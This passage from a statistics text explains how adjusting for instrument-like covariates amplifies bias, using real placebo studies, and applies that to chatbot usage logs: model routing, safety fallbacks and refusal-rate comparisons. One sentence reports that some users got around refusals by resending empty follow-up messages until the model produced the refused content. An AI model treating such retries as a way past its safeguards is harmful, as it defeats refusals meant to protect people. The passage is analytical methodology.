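Adjustment increases bias only if less than about 3.5% of the variation is random. At 10%, adjustment halves the bias, and at 50% it removes most of it. (The formula gives −0.74 in the top row, while the simulated average was −0.73 after rounding.) Like the earlier result for a covariate almost perfectly correlated with U, this is a reason for caution when treatment follows a nearly fixed rule, but not a reason to expect that adjusting for good proxies for a confounder will usually increase bias.

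Stokes and colleagues also simulated a single confounder that was only weakly linked to the outcome. With a true effect of 0.2, adjusting for it added 0.14 to the bias, an increase of about 65%. This near-instrument case requires no unusual structure beyond a strong link to treatment.

### Why automatic selection keeps instruments

Analysts with hundreds of covariates often let an algorithm choose among them. Stokes and colleagues list several common methods. Lasso regression shrinks weak coefficients to zero, stepwise selection adds or removes one variable at a time, and change-in-estimate selection keeps a variable if adjusting for it changes the estimated treatment effect. Others select variables that predict the treatment, the outcome or both. These methods generally assume that some subset of the measured variables is enough to control for confounding. Stokes and colleagues argue that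 they can fail badly when that assumption is even slightly wrong.

In the earlier linear example, the true effect of T is −0.2, the instrument Z has a correlation of 0.8 with T, and U affects both T and Y by 0.3. Z has no direct effect on Y, so a good procedure would leave it out. But an algorithm that selects predictors of treatment will pick Z first, because nothing else in the data predicts T as well.

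Looking for predictors of the outcome doesn't solve the problem. In a regression of Y on T and Z, the coefficient on Z is

−α_Z α_U β_U / (1 − α_Z²) = −0.8 × 0.09 / 0.36 = −0.20.

Z has this coefficient because T is a collider between Z and U. The apparent effect of Z is as large as the true effect of T. With enough data, a lasso or stepwise regression that includes T will keep Z, because Z improves the prediction of Y. The change-in-estimate rule also keeps Z, because adjusting for it moves the estimated effect of T from −0.11 to +0.05.

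More data makes each of these selections more certain. In a log of 100,000 prompts, even a correlation of 0.01 between a covariate and the treatment is about three standard errors from zero, so a significance test would keep almost anything related to the treatment. A machine-learning model that predicts treatment more accurately can make bias amplification worse. These algorithms are good at prediction, but prediction alone can't distinguish an instrument from a confounder.

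### A placebo study of phone calls and voting

We can't learn from simulated data which coefficients occur in practice, so Middleton and colleagues looked for real data in which they could observe the bias directly. They used a 2006 experiment with 463,489 people, in which researchers randomly assigned some voters to receive a recorded phone message urging them to vote. Not everyone assigned to receive the message got it.

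Middleton and colleagues ignored the experimental comparison and compared people who received the call with people who didn't, as an observational study would. The two groups differ in relevant ways; for instance, people who received the call were less likely to have died or moved away. As a placebo test, they used voting in elections before 2006 as the outcome. A call in 2006 could not have changed those votes, so the true effect is zero and the estimate equals the bias.

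The instrument here is random assignment, which strongly affects who received a call. The table shows some of the estimates in percentage points, all of which should be zero.

| Outcome | Past turnout also adjusted for | Baseline estimate | With assignment added | With precincts added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 general election | No | 13.8 | 47.8 | 27.2 |
| 2004 general election | Yes | 1.7 | 7.7 | 3.7 |
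| 2004 primary | No | 9.4 | 28.5 | 17.2 |
| 2004 primary | Yes | 2.5 | 6.2 | 3.7 |

Adjusting for assignment more than tripled the bias for the 2004 general election. The standard errors are about half a point or less, so chance can't explain the increase. The other four elections in the study showed the same pattern.

This happens because holding assignment fixed changes who is being compared. In the raw comparison, the people who received no call include everyone in the control condition, who are a fair cross-section of voters. Holding assignment fixed removes them and compares only people assigned a call, those the call reached against those it didn't. A high proportion of the people it didn't reach had moved, died or never answered the phone.

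Because the true effect is zero, Middleton and colleagues could also divide the bias into its parts. Assignment explains about 71% of the variation in contact. Multiplying the adjusted bias of 47.8 points by the remaining 29% gives 14.0 points, which is the bias from U before amplification. The other 33.7 points are amplification. (These are the published figures, calculated before rounding.) The raw bias was 13.8 points, so leaving assignment out contributed −0.2 points, close to the zero expected from a true instrument.

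In the same table, adjusting for everything, including the instrument, left much more bias than choosing the right covariates but less than adjusting for nothing. Adjusting for turnout in other elections reduced the bias from 13.8 points to 1.7. Adjusting for the instrument as well left a bias of 7.7 points, a little over half the raw figure. For the 2004 primary, adjusting for both reduced the bias from 9.4 points to 6.2.

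### Group fixed effects as amplifiers

The last column of the table adds fixed effects for precincts. A fixed-effects regression includes a separate indicator for every group, so it compares people only with others in the same group. Economists and political scientists use it to remove all differences between groups, including unmeasured ones. They generally regard it as harmless apart from some loss of precision.

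Here precinct fixed effects nearly doubled the bias, from 13.8 points to 27.2. Middleton and colleagues attribute 13.5 points of the adjusted bias to amplification, and only 0.1 points of the unadjusted bias to omitting precincts. Adjusting first for past turnout made the biases much smaller, but adding precincts still roughly doubled the bias for the general election.

Precincts are not instruments, since turnout can differ between them for many reasons unrelated to phone calls. What matters is whether those differences line up with differences in treatment. If the groups are of equal size and T has variance 1, then

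bias from leaving out the groups = covariance, across groups, of each group's effect on T and its effect on Y.

In an example with four precincts, two have many calls and two have few. Each pair has one precinct with high turnout and one with low turnout, so the covariance between precincts' calls and turnout is zero. Precinct affects both calls and turnout, but leaving it out creates no bias. Adding precinct fixed effects therefore removes no confounding, but it still discards the variation in calls between precincts and amplifies any bias from U.

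An analyst can't check this condition by estimating the covariance, because U also biases the regression's estimates of the groups' effects on Y. The error in each estimate is proportional to the group's effect on T. The estimated covariance is therefore off by the variance of the groups' effects on T multiplied by the amplified bias, which the analyst doesn't know.

The strength of the result is partly due to the design of the original experiment. In 1,597 of the precincts, the researchers assigned everyone to the same condition, so comparisons within those precincts also hold random assignment fixed. In another 5,838, they randomized by household. Ordinary studies rarely have groups whose treatment rates differ because of random assignment. But a product launched in some regions before others could create a similar pattern, and the same question arises when an analyst compares models within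 each user's prompts.

Middleton and colleagues adapted a graphical tool for exploring how much bias different unmeasured confounders would cause. For the general election with past turnout included, a confounder with a coefficient of 0.1 for contact and 0.05 for turnout would imply a bias of 2.4 points without precinct fixed effects and 4.4 with them. The analyst can compare those coefficients with the ones for measured covariates, such as turnout in the 2000 general election, which has coefficients of about 0.03 and 0.19. For these data, the graph would have given an analyst who didn't know the true effect reason to be wary of fixed effects.

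### Village councils and bias unmasking

Middleton and colleagues found a different problem in data on village councils in India. Some councils must reserve their presidency for a member of a disadvantaged group. Officials rank the councils in each district by that group's population, reserve the presidencies of those above a cutoff, and move down the list at later elections. The original researchers compared councils just above and below the cutoff. Middleton and colleagues instead compared all the councils, which introduces confounding because councils higher on the list have larger disadvantaged populations.

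They tested whether reserving a presidency in 2007 affected seven government programmes in 2006. The true effect is again zero. The table shows estimates for two of the programmes, in thousands of rupees, with standard errors in brackets.

| Programme | Unadjusted | With district fixed effects | Bias from U | Amplification | Bias from leaving districts out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water infrastructure | 0.3 (3.9) | −10.2 (4.0) | −9.0 | −1.2 | +9.3 |
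| IAY scheme | 33.4 (12.4) | −34.0 (8.9) | −30.0 | −4.1 | +63.4 |

For water infrastructure, the raw comparison is almost exactly right because two large biases cancel. District fixed effects remove the positive bias and leave the negative one. Amplification accounts for only about a tenth of the change in the estimate, because districts explain only about 12% of the variation in which councils had a reserved seat. Checking how well the covariates predict treatment would not have revealed the problem.

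The IAY results may worry practitioners more, although the article spends little time on them. Adding fixed effects reverses the sign of the total bias but hardly changes its size, and the estimates with and without fixed effects are both more than two and a half standard errors from zero. Depending on whether they included fixed effects, analysts would wrongly report that reserved presidencies significantly increased spending or that they significantly reduced it.

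Fixed effects reduced the bias for some outcomes. The estimate for latrines moved from −12.3 to −5.7, and the estimate for another programme, Ashraya, from 3.4 to 0.4. By the published estimates, fixed effects increased the bias for three of the seven outcomes (the article's text counts two). When the analysis also included village population, spending and other covariates, fixed effects increased the bias for six. Middleton and colleagues take this as a sign that other covariates can determine whether an adjustment helps. That is plausible, but the count of six is weak evidence for it, because only the change for water infrastructure was more than twice its standard error.

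### Instrumental-variable estimates as a benchmark

Most datasets have no outcome that the treatment is known not to affect. Researchers can instead compare the adjusted and unadjusted estimates with an instrumental-variable estimate, which remains correct under unmeasured confounding if the instrument is valid. Ding and colleagues report two examples. One, from Bhattacharya and Vogt, concerns the effect of small third-grade classes on reading scores. The other, from a textbook by Wooldridge, concerns the effect of at least seven years of education on a woman's number of living children, with birth in the first half of the year as the instrument. Standard errors are in brackets.

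| Estimate | Class size and reading | Education and fertility |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental variable | 8.73 (2.01) | 2.47 (0.59) |
| Unadjusted for the instrument | 6.00 (1.34) | 1.77 (0.07) |
| Adjusted for the instrument | 2.97 (1.84) | 1.76 (0.07) |

(As printed, the fertility figures would mean that education increases the number of children. A minus sign may be missing, but this doesn't affect the comparison of their sizes.)

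In the class-size example, adjusting for the instrument doubles the distance from the benchmark, from 2.73 to 5.76. In the fertility example, adjustment barely changes the distance. The strength of the instruments explains most of this difference. In a linear model, the standard error of an instrumental-variable estimate is roughly the unadjusted one divided by the correlation between Z and T. The ratios of the standard errors suggest correlations of about 0.67 for class size and 0.12 for education, which give multipliers of about 1.8 and 1.01. Multiplying the unadjusted distances by these gives predicted adjusted estimates of 3.8 and 1.76, compared with published figures of 2.97 and 1.76. The match for class size is only rough, partly because that analysis used propensity scores instead of a simple regression.

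The benchmarks are uncertain, though. The 95% interval for the class-size benchmark runs from about 4.8 to 12.7, which includes the unadjusted estimate but not the adjusted one. This is evidence for leaving the instrument out, but it doesn't establish how large either bias is. For fertility, the interval is 1.31 to 3.62 and includes both the adjusted and unadjusted estimates, so there may be no unmeasured confounding, and therefore no bias for adjustment to amplify.

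The instrumental-variable estimate can be biased as well as imprecise. If Z has a direct effect on Y, the estimate is wrong by that effect divided by the effect of Z on T. Because the fertility instrument is weak, even a small link between season of birth and family circumstances would produce an error about eight times its size in standardized units. Huang and McCartan (2025) derive expressions for the bias from an imperfect instrument and show that unmeasured confounding of the outcome amplifies the consequences of the violation. Even a valid instrument gives the average effect only among people whose treatment it changed, which may differ from the effect in the whole population. Part of the gap between the estimate and the benchmark could therefore be a real difference in effects.

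Middleton and colleagues considered an instrumental-variable benchmark for turnout in 2006 but used turnout in past elections instead, because the true effect on past turnout is known to be zero, so the benchmark has no sampling error. This placebo test is cleaner, although past turnout may not be confounded in exactly the same way as turnout in 2006.

### How often adjustment does harm

The simulations suggest less harm from adjustment than the placebo studies do. Myers and colleagues usually found a small increase in error, while the phone-call data show a threefold increase. These findings are compatible because the multiplier depends on how much of the treatment the covariates explain. If they never explain more than a fifth of it in a simulation, the multiplier can't exceed 1.25, however many scenarios the simulation includes. Stokes and colleagues argue that some earlier simulation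 studies wrongly reassured applied researchers because they explored too little of the parameter space, though their own ten-covariate example goes to the other extreme.

Running more simulations would not show how common harm is, because their designers choose the coefficients. Placebo studies avoid this problem by using real data, and they show that both amplification and unmasking occur there. But their datasets are not a random sample of observational studies. The phone-call experiment was suitable because it contained a strong, randomly assigned instrument, which also made the amplification so large. Most observational studies contain no comparable variable, or at least none that their analysts would include in a regression without noticing.

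A useful estimate of how often adjustment increases bias would need placebo outcomes from a large set of ordinary studies, chosen before anyone knew the results and analyzed with and without their usual covariates. An analyst can learn more from the particular study than from any general rate by running a placebo test, if an earlier outcome is available, and checking how much of the variation in treatment the covariates explain.

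## Usage logs: comparing refusal and harm rates when users or routers choose the model

A few years ago, chatbot users often picked a model from a list. Now the product makes much of the choice, and developers publish some of the rules it follows. Those published rules help an analyst judge which covariates are safe to adjust for.

### How prompts reach a model

In ChatGPT, a user's plan limits which models they can choose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists GPT-5.6 Luna as the default for the Free and Go plans, whose users can't select the larger GPT-5.6 Sol. People on more expensive plans choose a model and a "thinking level", which sets how much the model reasons before it answers. In a company workspace, administrators may control which models are available. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*, Enterprise workspaces had no access to GPT-5.5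 Instant until an administrator turned it on.

Heavy use can also change which model responds. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, Plus and Go users can send 160 messages every three hours before a smaller version takes over. The limit for free users can vary with their market, the state of the system, abuse-prevention guardrails and their own usage.

New versions roll out gradually. When GPT-6 became available on an account, a user who had selected "Latest" moved to it automatically, while one who had selected GPT-5.6 Sol by name stayed on that model.

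Automatic routers choose a model for each prompt. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that bases this choice on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trained it continuously on when users switched models, which responses they preferred and how often answers were correct, so the routing rule could change from month to month. On the Plus and Pro plans, the fast setting no longer moves complex requests to a higher thinking level, but OpenAI says ChatGPT can still switch automatically for safety.

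Safety switches distort a refusal comparison the most, because the prompt features that trigger them also draw refusals. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that automated classifiers check every request to Claude Opus 5 and 5.5. If they flag a request for exploit code, Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, may answer instead. Opus 4.8 then stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back.

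Where a blocked request goes depends on the model and the topic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* names Opus 4.8 as the model that receives requests blocked on Fable 5, while its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* names Opus 5 for biology requests. Some requests, such as attempts to extract a model's internal reasoning, are blocked without being sent to another model.

Fallback also makes it unclear whose refusal to count. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers who use Claude through its programming interface, explains that a response names the model that finally answered, while a separate list records every attempt. Suppose N receives 100,000 requests and its classifiers decline 1,000. All 1,000 pass to O, which answers 700 and refuses 300. An analyst who looks only at the final responses will count no refusals in 99,000 requests for N and 300 in 1,000 for O.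 But N declined 1% of the requests it received, and 0.3% of all requests ended without an answer.

These are all legitimate measures, but only the attempt-level record shows what N did, and even that record depends on settings. Fallback is on by default in Claude's apps, but developers have to set it up. If the fallback model is overloaded, the original refusal stands, so server load can change the refusal rate in a log of final responses. The classifiers' decisions also don't capture when a model declines in ordinary prose, so the analyst has to find those refusals by reading or labelling the answers.

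### A published comparison from production traffic

Developers can sample real conversations to see how often their models fail. OpenAI recommends this as a complement to written test prompts, which can be narrow, unrepresentative or recognizable as tests. For example, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's responses now fall short of the company's guidelines 65% to 80% less often in several areas related to mental health.

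The baseline is the August 15, 2025 version of GPT-5. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) dates the updated model to October 3. OpenAI also compared the updated model with the baseline on fixed sets of more than 1,000 difficult conversations per area. The last column of the table converts OpenAI's compliance scores into reductions in failures.

| Area | Reduction in production traffic | Failures on fixed conversations, before and after | Reduction on fixed conversations |
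|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 73% → 8% | 89% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 23% → 9% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | about 80% | 50% → 3% | 94% |

The new model almost certainly does better on the fixed conversations by OpenAI's own standard. Clinicians also preferred it. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers than from the older GPT-4o, although they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. The production figures are harder to attribute to the model.

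Over the same period, OpenAI also redirected sensitive conversations that began with other models to safer ones, expanded access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take breaks. The redirected conversations may have been harder than those the default model already handled. If they were, and the traffic figure covers only the default model, the figure would understate that model's improvement. The self-harm figure describes "our models" after the rollout of the new model and additional safeguards, so it seems to measure the whole product rather than compare two models on the same prompts.

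These conversations are also hard to detect because they are rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a random sample of a million messages would contain about 100. To find a useful share of these conversations, OpenAI has to tolerate false alarms from its detector. If a revised detector flagged twice as many conversations, and the extra ones were all false alarms that any model would answer acceptably, the measured failure rate would halve with no change in the model. Using the same detector for both periods would avoid this. OpenAI doesn't describe how it handled this problem, and it gives no sample sizes or margins of error for the production figures.

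Covariate adjustment could correct for a measured change in topic or severity, but not for the date. Every conversation went to the old version before the rollout, and nearly every one went to the new version afterwards, so the two versions can be compared on the same day only during the changeover. The GPT-5 system card reports that sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paid users in early A/B tests, which avoid this problem by running both models over the same period.

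### WildChat and LMSYS

Outside researchers mostly rely on two public collections of conversations. WildChat comes from a free chatbot that served OpenAI's models in exchange for permission to share the conversations. Each record includes the time, a hashed IP address, the exact model version and the sampling settings. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a public demonstration site and covers April to August 2023. Its records include a model name but no time, IP address or sampling settings, so an analyst can't adjust for date or compare prompts from the same user.

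*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* attributes the difference between the collections to how people used them. LMSYS users mainly tested models, often with edge cases and ill-defined tasks, while WildChat users brought longer and more complex work. To count refusals, the researchers sampled 1,000 turns for each of three kinds of user feedback in each collection, grouped similar responses by computer and picked out the group that looked like refusals. This gave the figures of about 2.5% for LMSYS and under 1% for WildChat.

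Kireyev also published refusal counts, using a language model to label each answer, and got much higher rates, from 6.3% to 21.8% for models in LMSYS and from 1.9% to 5.7% in ordinary WildChat traffic. LMSYS has higher rates under both methods, but the method changes the rate more than the collection does, so refusal rates from different papers shouldn't be compared.

Prompts also differ between models on the same site. When LMSYS users picked the model themselves, 5.7% of opening messages to Claude-1 and 34.2% of those to Vicuna-33b had a moderation score above 0.01, a low threshold for possibly risky content. Vicuna-33b still had the lowest refusal rate of any LMSYS model for which Kireyev gives one, so a raw comparison would understate how permissive it was.

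Adjusting for the moderation score, though a natural choice, can leave out a lot, as Kireyev's counts show. The table covers only conversations whose opening message scored above 0.01, and its rates are for the first answer.

| Model | Refused in LMSYS | Refused in WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 196 of 579 (34%) | 2,613 of 29,936 (9%) |
| GPT-4 | 184 of 622 (30%) | 884 of 21,400 (4%) |

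The rates differ by a factor of four for one model and seven for the other. Some of this may come from differences between model versions, since LMSYS records only a general model name, and LMSYS users could also adjust the sampling settings. But most likely, the prompts that score above 0.01 are very different in the two datasets. An analyst who compared one model's LMSYS prompts with another's WildChat prompts at this level of risk could easily mistake a difference between users for a difference between models.

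The refusal labels can also mislead. In two samples of WildChat traffic, the same version of GPT-4o-mini refused 13.3% and 4.0% of risky opening messages according to Kireyev's main labels, but 4.6% and 4.5% according to a second classifier, WildGuard. The difference seems to come from soft refusals, in which the model declines part of a request and offers something else, because the two classifiers label these differently. If N gives more soft refusals than O, adjusting for covariates will not fix the resulting error.

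### Topic and intent

Prompt topic is the clearest confounder in a usage log. It affects which model users and routers choose, and models refuse more on some topics than others. An analyst should normally adjust for topic, along with language and any information in the log about the user's purpose.

The main difficulty is measuring the content and intent of requests. A label such as "cybersecurity" covers both someone fixing a website and someone attacking one. Intent matters even more, but logs often don't reveal it because both people may type the same words. If the outcome is refusal, identical inputs pose no problem, since the model can respond only to what it receives. But a log may omit some of that input. Anthropic's classifiers also check memory, files, search results and content from connected services, so a harmless-looking message can trigger a model switch because of an attachment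 missing from the log.

Safety routing can also make it impossible to compare the models on some prompts. If every flagged exploit request to N goes to O, the log contains no answers from N on those prompts, and adjusting for topic can't supply them. The analyst can compare the models on the remaining topics and should limit the claim to those. If the analyst includes the flagged prompts, regression software will extrapolate to them from N's behaviour on ordinary prompts and still report an estimate with a standard error.

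### Product defaults and rollout dates

A default affects which model answers without necessarily having anything to do with what the user asks, so it is a candidate instrument. This invented example shows what adjusting for it can do. Both models refuse 40% of prompts from users with risky intent (U = 1) and 5% of the rest (U = 0). N is the default for half of the accounts (Z = 1), independently of intent, and half of all prompts come from users with risky intent. The chance that N answers is

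P(T = 1) = 0.1 + 0.6Z + 0.2U.

There is no true difference between the models, so any gap is bias.

| Prompts | Risky share, N / O | Refused by N | Refused by O | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60% / 40% | 26.00% | 19.00% | 7.0 |
| N is the default | 56% / 25% | 24.69% | 13.75% | 10.9 |
| O is the default | 75% / 44% | 31.25% | 20.31% | 10.9 |

Adjusting for the default increases the bias from 7.0 to 10.9 points. As with the promoted menu, holding the default fixed gives more weight to users who switched, and risky intent affects which way they switch. The correlation between Z and T is 0.6, so the linear formula gives a multiplier of 1 / (1 − 0.36) = 1.56, which is exact here. If the default raised the chance of N by 20 points instead of 60, with the average unchanged, adjustment would increase the bias only to 7.3 points.

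Suppose the analyst also has a topic label that identifies risky intent correctly 80% of the time. Adjusting for the label alone reduces the bias to 4.5 points. Adjusting for both the label and the default leaves a bias of 7.6 points, which is worse than adjusting for nothing. Putting every logged field into the regression may therefore look careful, but it can include covariates that increase bias along with those that reduce it.

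In practice, ChatGPT's defaults depend on the price plan, which is closer to a near-instrument than to a true instrument. Suppose that in the example N is the default for paying customers, and that either model refuses their prompts d percentage points more often than other customers' prompts. The raw bias becomes 7.0 + 0.6d, while the adjusted bias stays at 10.9. Adjusting for plan then reduces bias if d is more than about 6.6 points. If paying customers ask tamer questions, d is negative and 0.6d offsets part of the 7.0, so adjustment usually increases the bias.

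A default that varies within a plan is a better candidate for an instrument. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) for October 26, 2026, mention that some Plus and Pro users might see GPT-6.1 Terra at Medium instead of GPT-6.1 Sol at Light among the default presets in one part of ChatGPT. The preset is close to an ideal instrument if OpenAI chose those users at random, but it may not be if OpenAI chose them by country or past usage. The preset changes both the model and the thinking level, so it can't separate their effects.

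A rollout date may not be a valid instrument, even though no user picks it, because prompts also change over time. Kireyev followed one fixed version of GPT-4 Turbo in WildChat's risky traffic and found that its refusal rate rose from 8.4% in November 2023 to 25.4% in March 2024. The version and sampling settings hardly varied, so the prompts had presumably changed. An analyst who compared this version with a model released in March could have attributed the effect of that change to the new model.

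Dates are more useful during a staggered rollout, when accounts with and without the new model are active on the same day. The analyst should usually adjust for the date in this case, because prompts change over time. Whether to adjust for an account's place in the queue depends on how the company set the order. If the order was random, place in the queue is an instrument and should be left out of the regression.

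### Account history

Account history might be a collider. Companies review accounts for many reasons, some of which affect model choice while others affect refusals. In a second invented example, half of the prompts come from large customers (U₁ = 1) and, independently, half come from customers who do sensitive work (U₂ = 1). N handles 80% of prompts from large customers and 20% of the others. Both models refuse 30% of prompts from customers who do sensitive work and 10% of the others. Again there is no true difference in refusal rates between the models, and the raw gap is zero because U₁ and U₂ are unrelated.

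Suppose the company reviews an account exactly when the customer is large or does sensitive work. Among reviewed accounts, N refuses 21.1% of prompts and O refuses 26.7%. O's rate is higher because most of its prompts in this group come from small customers, who are reviewed only if they do sensitive work. Both models refuse 10% of prompts from unreviewed accounts, which are small and do no sensitive work. Reviewed accounts send three-quarters of all prompts, so the average gap after adjusting for review is −4.2 points, and the adjustment alone makes N look safer.

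That result depends on the strict rule. If the company instead reviews accounts with probability 0.3 + 0.2U₁ + 0.2U₂, many reviews happen for reasons unrelated to U₁ or U₂, and adjusting for review gives a gap of −0.5 points. This gap has the same sign as before but is about an eighth of the size. That is consistent with algebraic and simulation results showing that M-bias is usually small unless the links to the collider are strong.

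The independence of U₁ and U₂ is also doubtful. Suppose customers doing sensitive work send 55% of the prompts from large customers and 45% of those from small customers. The raw gap is then 1.2 points. Adjusting for review status reduces it to 0.6 under the looser review rule but changes it to −3.5 under the strict one. The case for leaving review status out therefore depends mostly on knowing that the company follows something close to a fixed rule, which an outside analyst will seldom know.

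Other parts of an account's history are more likely to be confounders. Anthropic says it is factoring account trust signals into its safeguards. It also lets organizations doing legitimate security work apply to a programme that reduces restrictions on Opus 5 but not Opus 5.5. Membership therefore affects both which model a security team prefers and how often that model refuses, so the analyst should adjust for it. Because organizations must do security work to qualify, adjusting for membership may also introduce some collider bias, but the direct confounding is probably larger.

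Past refusals are harder to classify. A user's count of past refusals depends on which models they used and how sensitive their prompts were, so it is a collider between model preference and sensitive work. It is also one of the best available measures of sensitive work. In most logs, its value as a measure probably matters more than the collider bias, but this is a judgment. Reporting the estimate with and without adjustment for past refusals would at least show how much the result depends on it.

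### Comparing prompts from the same user

A user fixed effect compares each person's prompts to N with the same person's prompts to O. This removes the influence of stable traits such as occupation, which is a strong advantage when users choose models out of habit.

The fixed effect also discards everyone who used only one model, so the comparison depends on why the others switched. If a safety router caused the switches, the comparison can be badly wrong. Suppose half the accounts select N, the other half select O, and 5% of prompts in every account are risky. Both models refuse 40% of risky prompts and 2% of ordinary ones. When an account that selected N submits a risky prompt, the router sends it to O.

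N then receives only ordinary prompts and refuses 2.0% of them. O refuses 5.6% of its prompts, so the raw gap is −3.6 points. With user fixed effects, accounts that selected O don't affect the estimate because they never used N. The estimate comes from accounts that selected N, whose ordinary prompts went to N and risky prompts to O. The estimated gap is −38 points, although the models are identical.

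The fixed effects remove harmless variation between accounts and leave the variation caused by the router's decisions, as with the precincts in the phone-call data. Comparing only ordinary prompts would correctly give an estimate of zero for those prompts.

Fixed effects work better when people switch models for reasons unrelated to the prompt. A new default model introduced on a random date would be ideal. Switches caused by usage limits are only partly unrelated to the prompt, because the smaller model takes over late in a busy session, when the user may be retrying a request that has already failed. WildChat allows same-user comparisons, since most conversations in most of Kireyev's samples come from IP addresses that appear more than once, but a whole household or office can share an address.

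### Text embeddings

An analyst can adjust for a text embedding instead of hand-chosen topics. An embedding is a long list of numbers that represents a prompt, and similar prompts have similar numbers. Embeddings capture details that a topic label misses, including tone, format and whether the user is asking how malware works or requesting malware, so they are the closest practical substitute for adjusting for the full text.

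But an embedding also encodes details that don't affect refusals. Suppose an email program wraps all its requests in the same template and always sends them to model N. The template then predicts almost perfectly which model gets the request. If the template doesn't affect whether the model refuses, it acts like an instrument, and the analyst can't easily remove it because no single number in the embedding represents it.

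Analysts can gauge how much this might matter by checking how well the embedding predicts which model answered. They often measure this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen prompt sent to N has a higher predicted chance of going to N than a randomly chosen prompt sent to O. A value of 0.5 means no predictive power and 1 means perfect separation. The table gives rough multipliers for a linear regression that adjusts for the prediction score. It assumes that each model gets half of the prompts, that scores are normally distributed with equal spread in the two groups, and that the remaining confounder is unrelated to the score.

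| AUC for predicting the model | Share of variation in model choice explained | Multiplier on the remaining bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 12% | 1.1 |
| 0.80 | 26% | 1.4 |
| 0.90 | 45% | 1.8 |
| 0.95 | 58% | 2.4 |

A high AUC means that the estimate depends on a small and unusual part of the log, and that any confounding the embedding missed now biases the estimate more. Analysts trained in prediction may read a high AUC as a sign of success, but it doesn't show whether adjustment helped or hurt. If the embedding removed far more confounding than it left, adjustment reduced the total bias even though it multiplied the remainder by 2.4. In the earlier example, a label that was right 80% of the time reduced the bias by about a third, and an embedding could well do better.

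### What RAW measures

*RAW* is the most detailed attempt so far to adjust for embeddings in these logs. It studies refusal as the treatment rather than the outcome, so it doesn't compare models' refusal rates. Each analysis covers one model in one collection of conversations, and a larger effect of refusal on one model's users doesn't mean that the model refuses more.

The same prompt appears ten times in one group of conversations, and the model refused it nine times and answered it once. If chance decided which conversation got the answer, comparing what the users did next gives the effect of the refusal. Exact repeats are scarce, so the main analysis adjusts for a 1,024-number embedding of the opening message and its moderation score. It combines a statistical model of which users are refused with one of which users continue, and estimates the effect for conversations in which a refusal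 occurred.

Kireyev applied this to 354,127 conversations with 15 models, analyzed as 19 combinations of model and collection. Thirteen combinations had enough data for a reasonably precise estimate. In seven, a refusal reduced the share of users who continued by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points, and the other six showed no clear effect. For three successive versions of GPT-4, the reduction shrank from 17.4 points to 13.4 and then 9.8.

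Adjustment made a large difference for some models. For Koala-13b, refused users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue in the raw data but only 3 points less likely after adjustment. People who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever answer they get, so the raw comparison overstates the effect of refusal. This looks like ordinary confounding, and adjusting for an embedding seems to correct it well.

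For other models, the refusals were too predictable. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of risky prompts, and for nearly half of them the estimated chance of refusal was above 90%. Adjustment raised the estimated reduction from about 16 points to 24.5, but it fell to 18.0 when Kireyev dropped the prompts that were almost certain to be refused or almost certain not to be. For Claude-1 the corresponding figures are 11, 25.1 and 12.6. Kireyev calls this over-correction and attributes it to the statistical model extrapolating where there are few comparable conversations. Amplified confounding could produce a similar pattern, and it isn't possible to tell the two apart from these figures. Both models failed the precision test, so neither is among the thirteen.

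Repeat users further complicate these comparisons. For GPT-3.5-turbo in WildChat, a refusal appeared to make people 8.2 percentage points more likely to continue. Accounting for users with multiple conversations widened the standard error more than sixfold, giving an interval of −5.9 to 22.2. Many of these users were retrying the refused request, and 41% of their follow-up messages were empty, which often made the model try again and produce what it had refused. Comparisons of two models' refusal rates have the same problem, because a few persistent users can account for a large share of the refusals.

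Kireyev also calculated how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to overturn the results. In six of the thirteen cases, it would have to at least triple the odds of refusal between matched conversations. That is reassuring for those six, but a jailbreak phrase that affects the model's response but isn't reflected in the embedding might be strong enough.

The method suits Kireyev's question better than it suits a comparison of models. When the model and prompt are fixed, refusals depend heavily on chance, so most of the remaining variation doesn't bias the comparison. The choice of model has no similar source of randomness. After the analyst adjusts for the prompt's text, that choice still varies with defaults, price plans, habits and parts of the input missing from the log. Some of this variation doesn't cause bias either, but the analyst can't tell from the embedding how much.

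## Adjusting for what the model itself changed

Topic, price plan and account history exist before a model answers. A usage log also records what happened afterwards, such as whether the model refused, how long its answer was, what the user typed next and whether anyone reported the conversation. The pretreatment criterion excludes these later variables, but analysts often adjust for them, sometimes unintentionally. For example, an analyst who deletes refusals before calculating a harm rate has adjusted for refusal, because the comparison now includes only conversations in which the model didn't refuse.

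Random assignment doesn't make this safe. Suppose a company sends each prompt to N or O at random. Let L be the length of the answer, Y its harmfulness, and U how much step-by-step detail the prompt asks for, which nobody recorded. With every variable scaled to mean 0 and variance 1,

L = aT + cU + noise

Y = τT + bL + dU + noise.

Here τ is only the part of the model's effect that doesn't pass through length. The raw comparison correctly gives the whole effect, τ + ab. A regression of Y on T and L gives

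adjusted estimate = τ − acd / (1 − a²).

Adjusting for length removes the term ab, the harm that N does by writing more. It also adds a bias, because length is a collider between the model and U. If N tends to write more than O, then among answers of the same length, N's usually come from less demanding prompts than O's.

Suppose a = 0.4, b = 0.3, c = d = 0.5, and N affects harm only through length. N's true effect on harm is then +0.12, but the adjusted estimate is −0.12, so the more harmful model looks safer. The estimate is also wrong for the direct effect τ, which is zero.

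This collider bias passes through three links, one fewer than M-bias, so it is usually larger. If every link is 0.3, the collider bias is 0.030, nearly four times the M-bias.

### Harm among answered prompts

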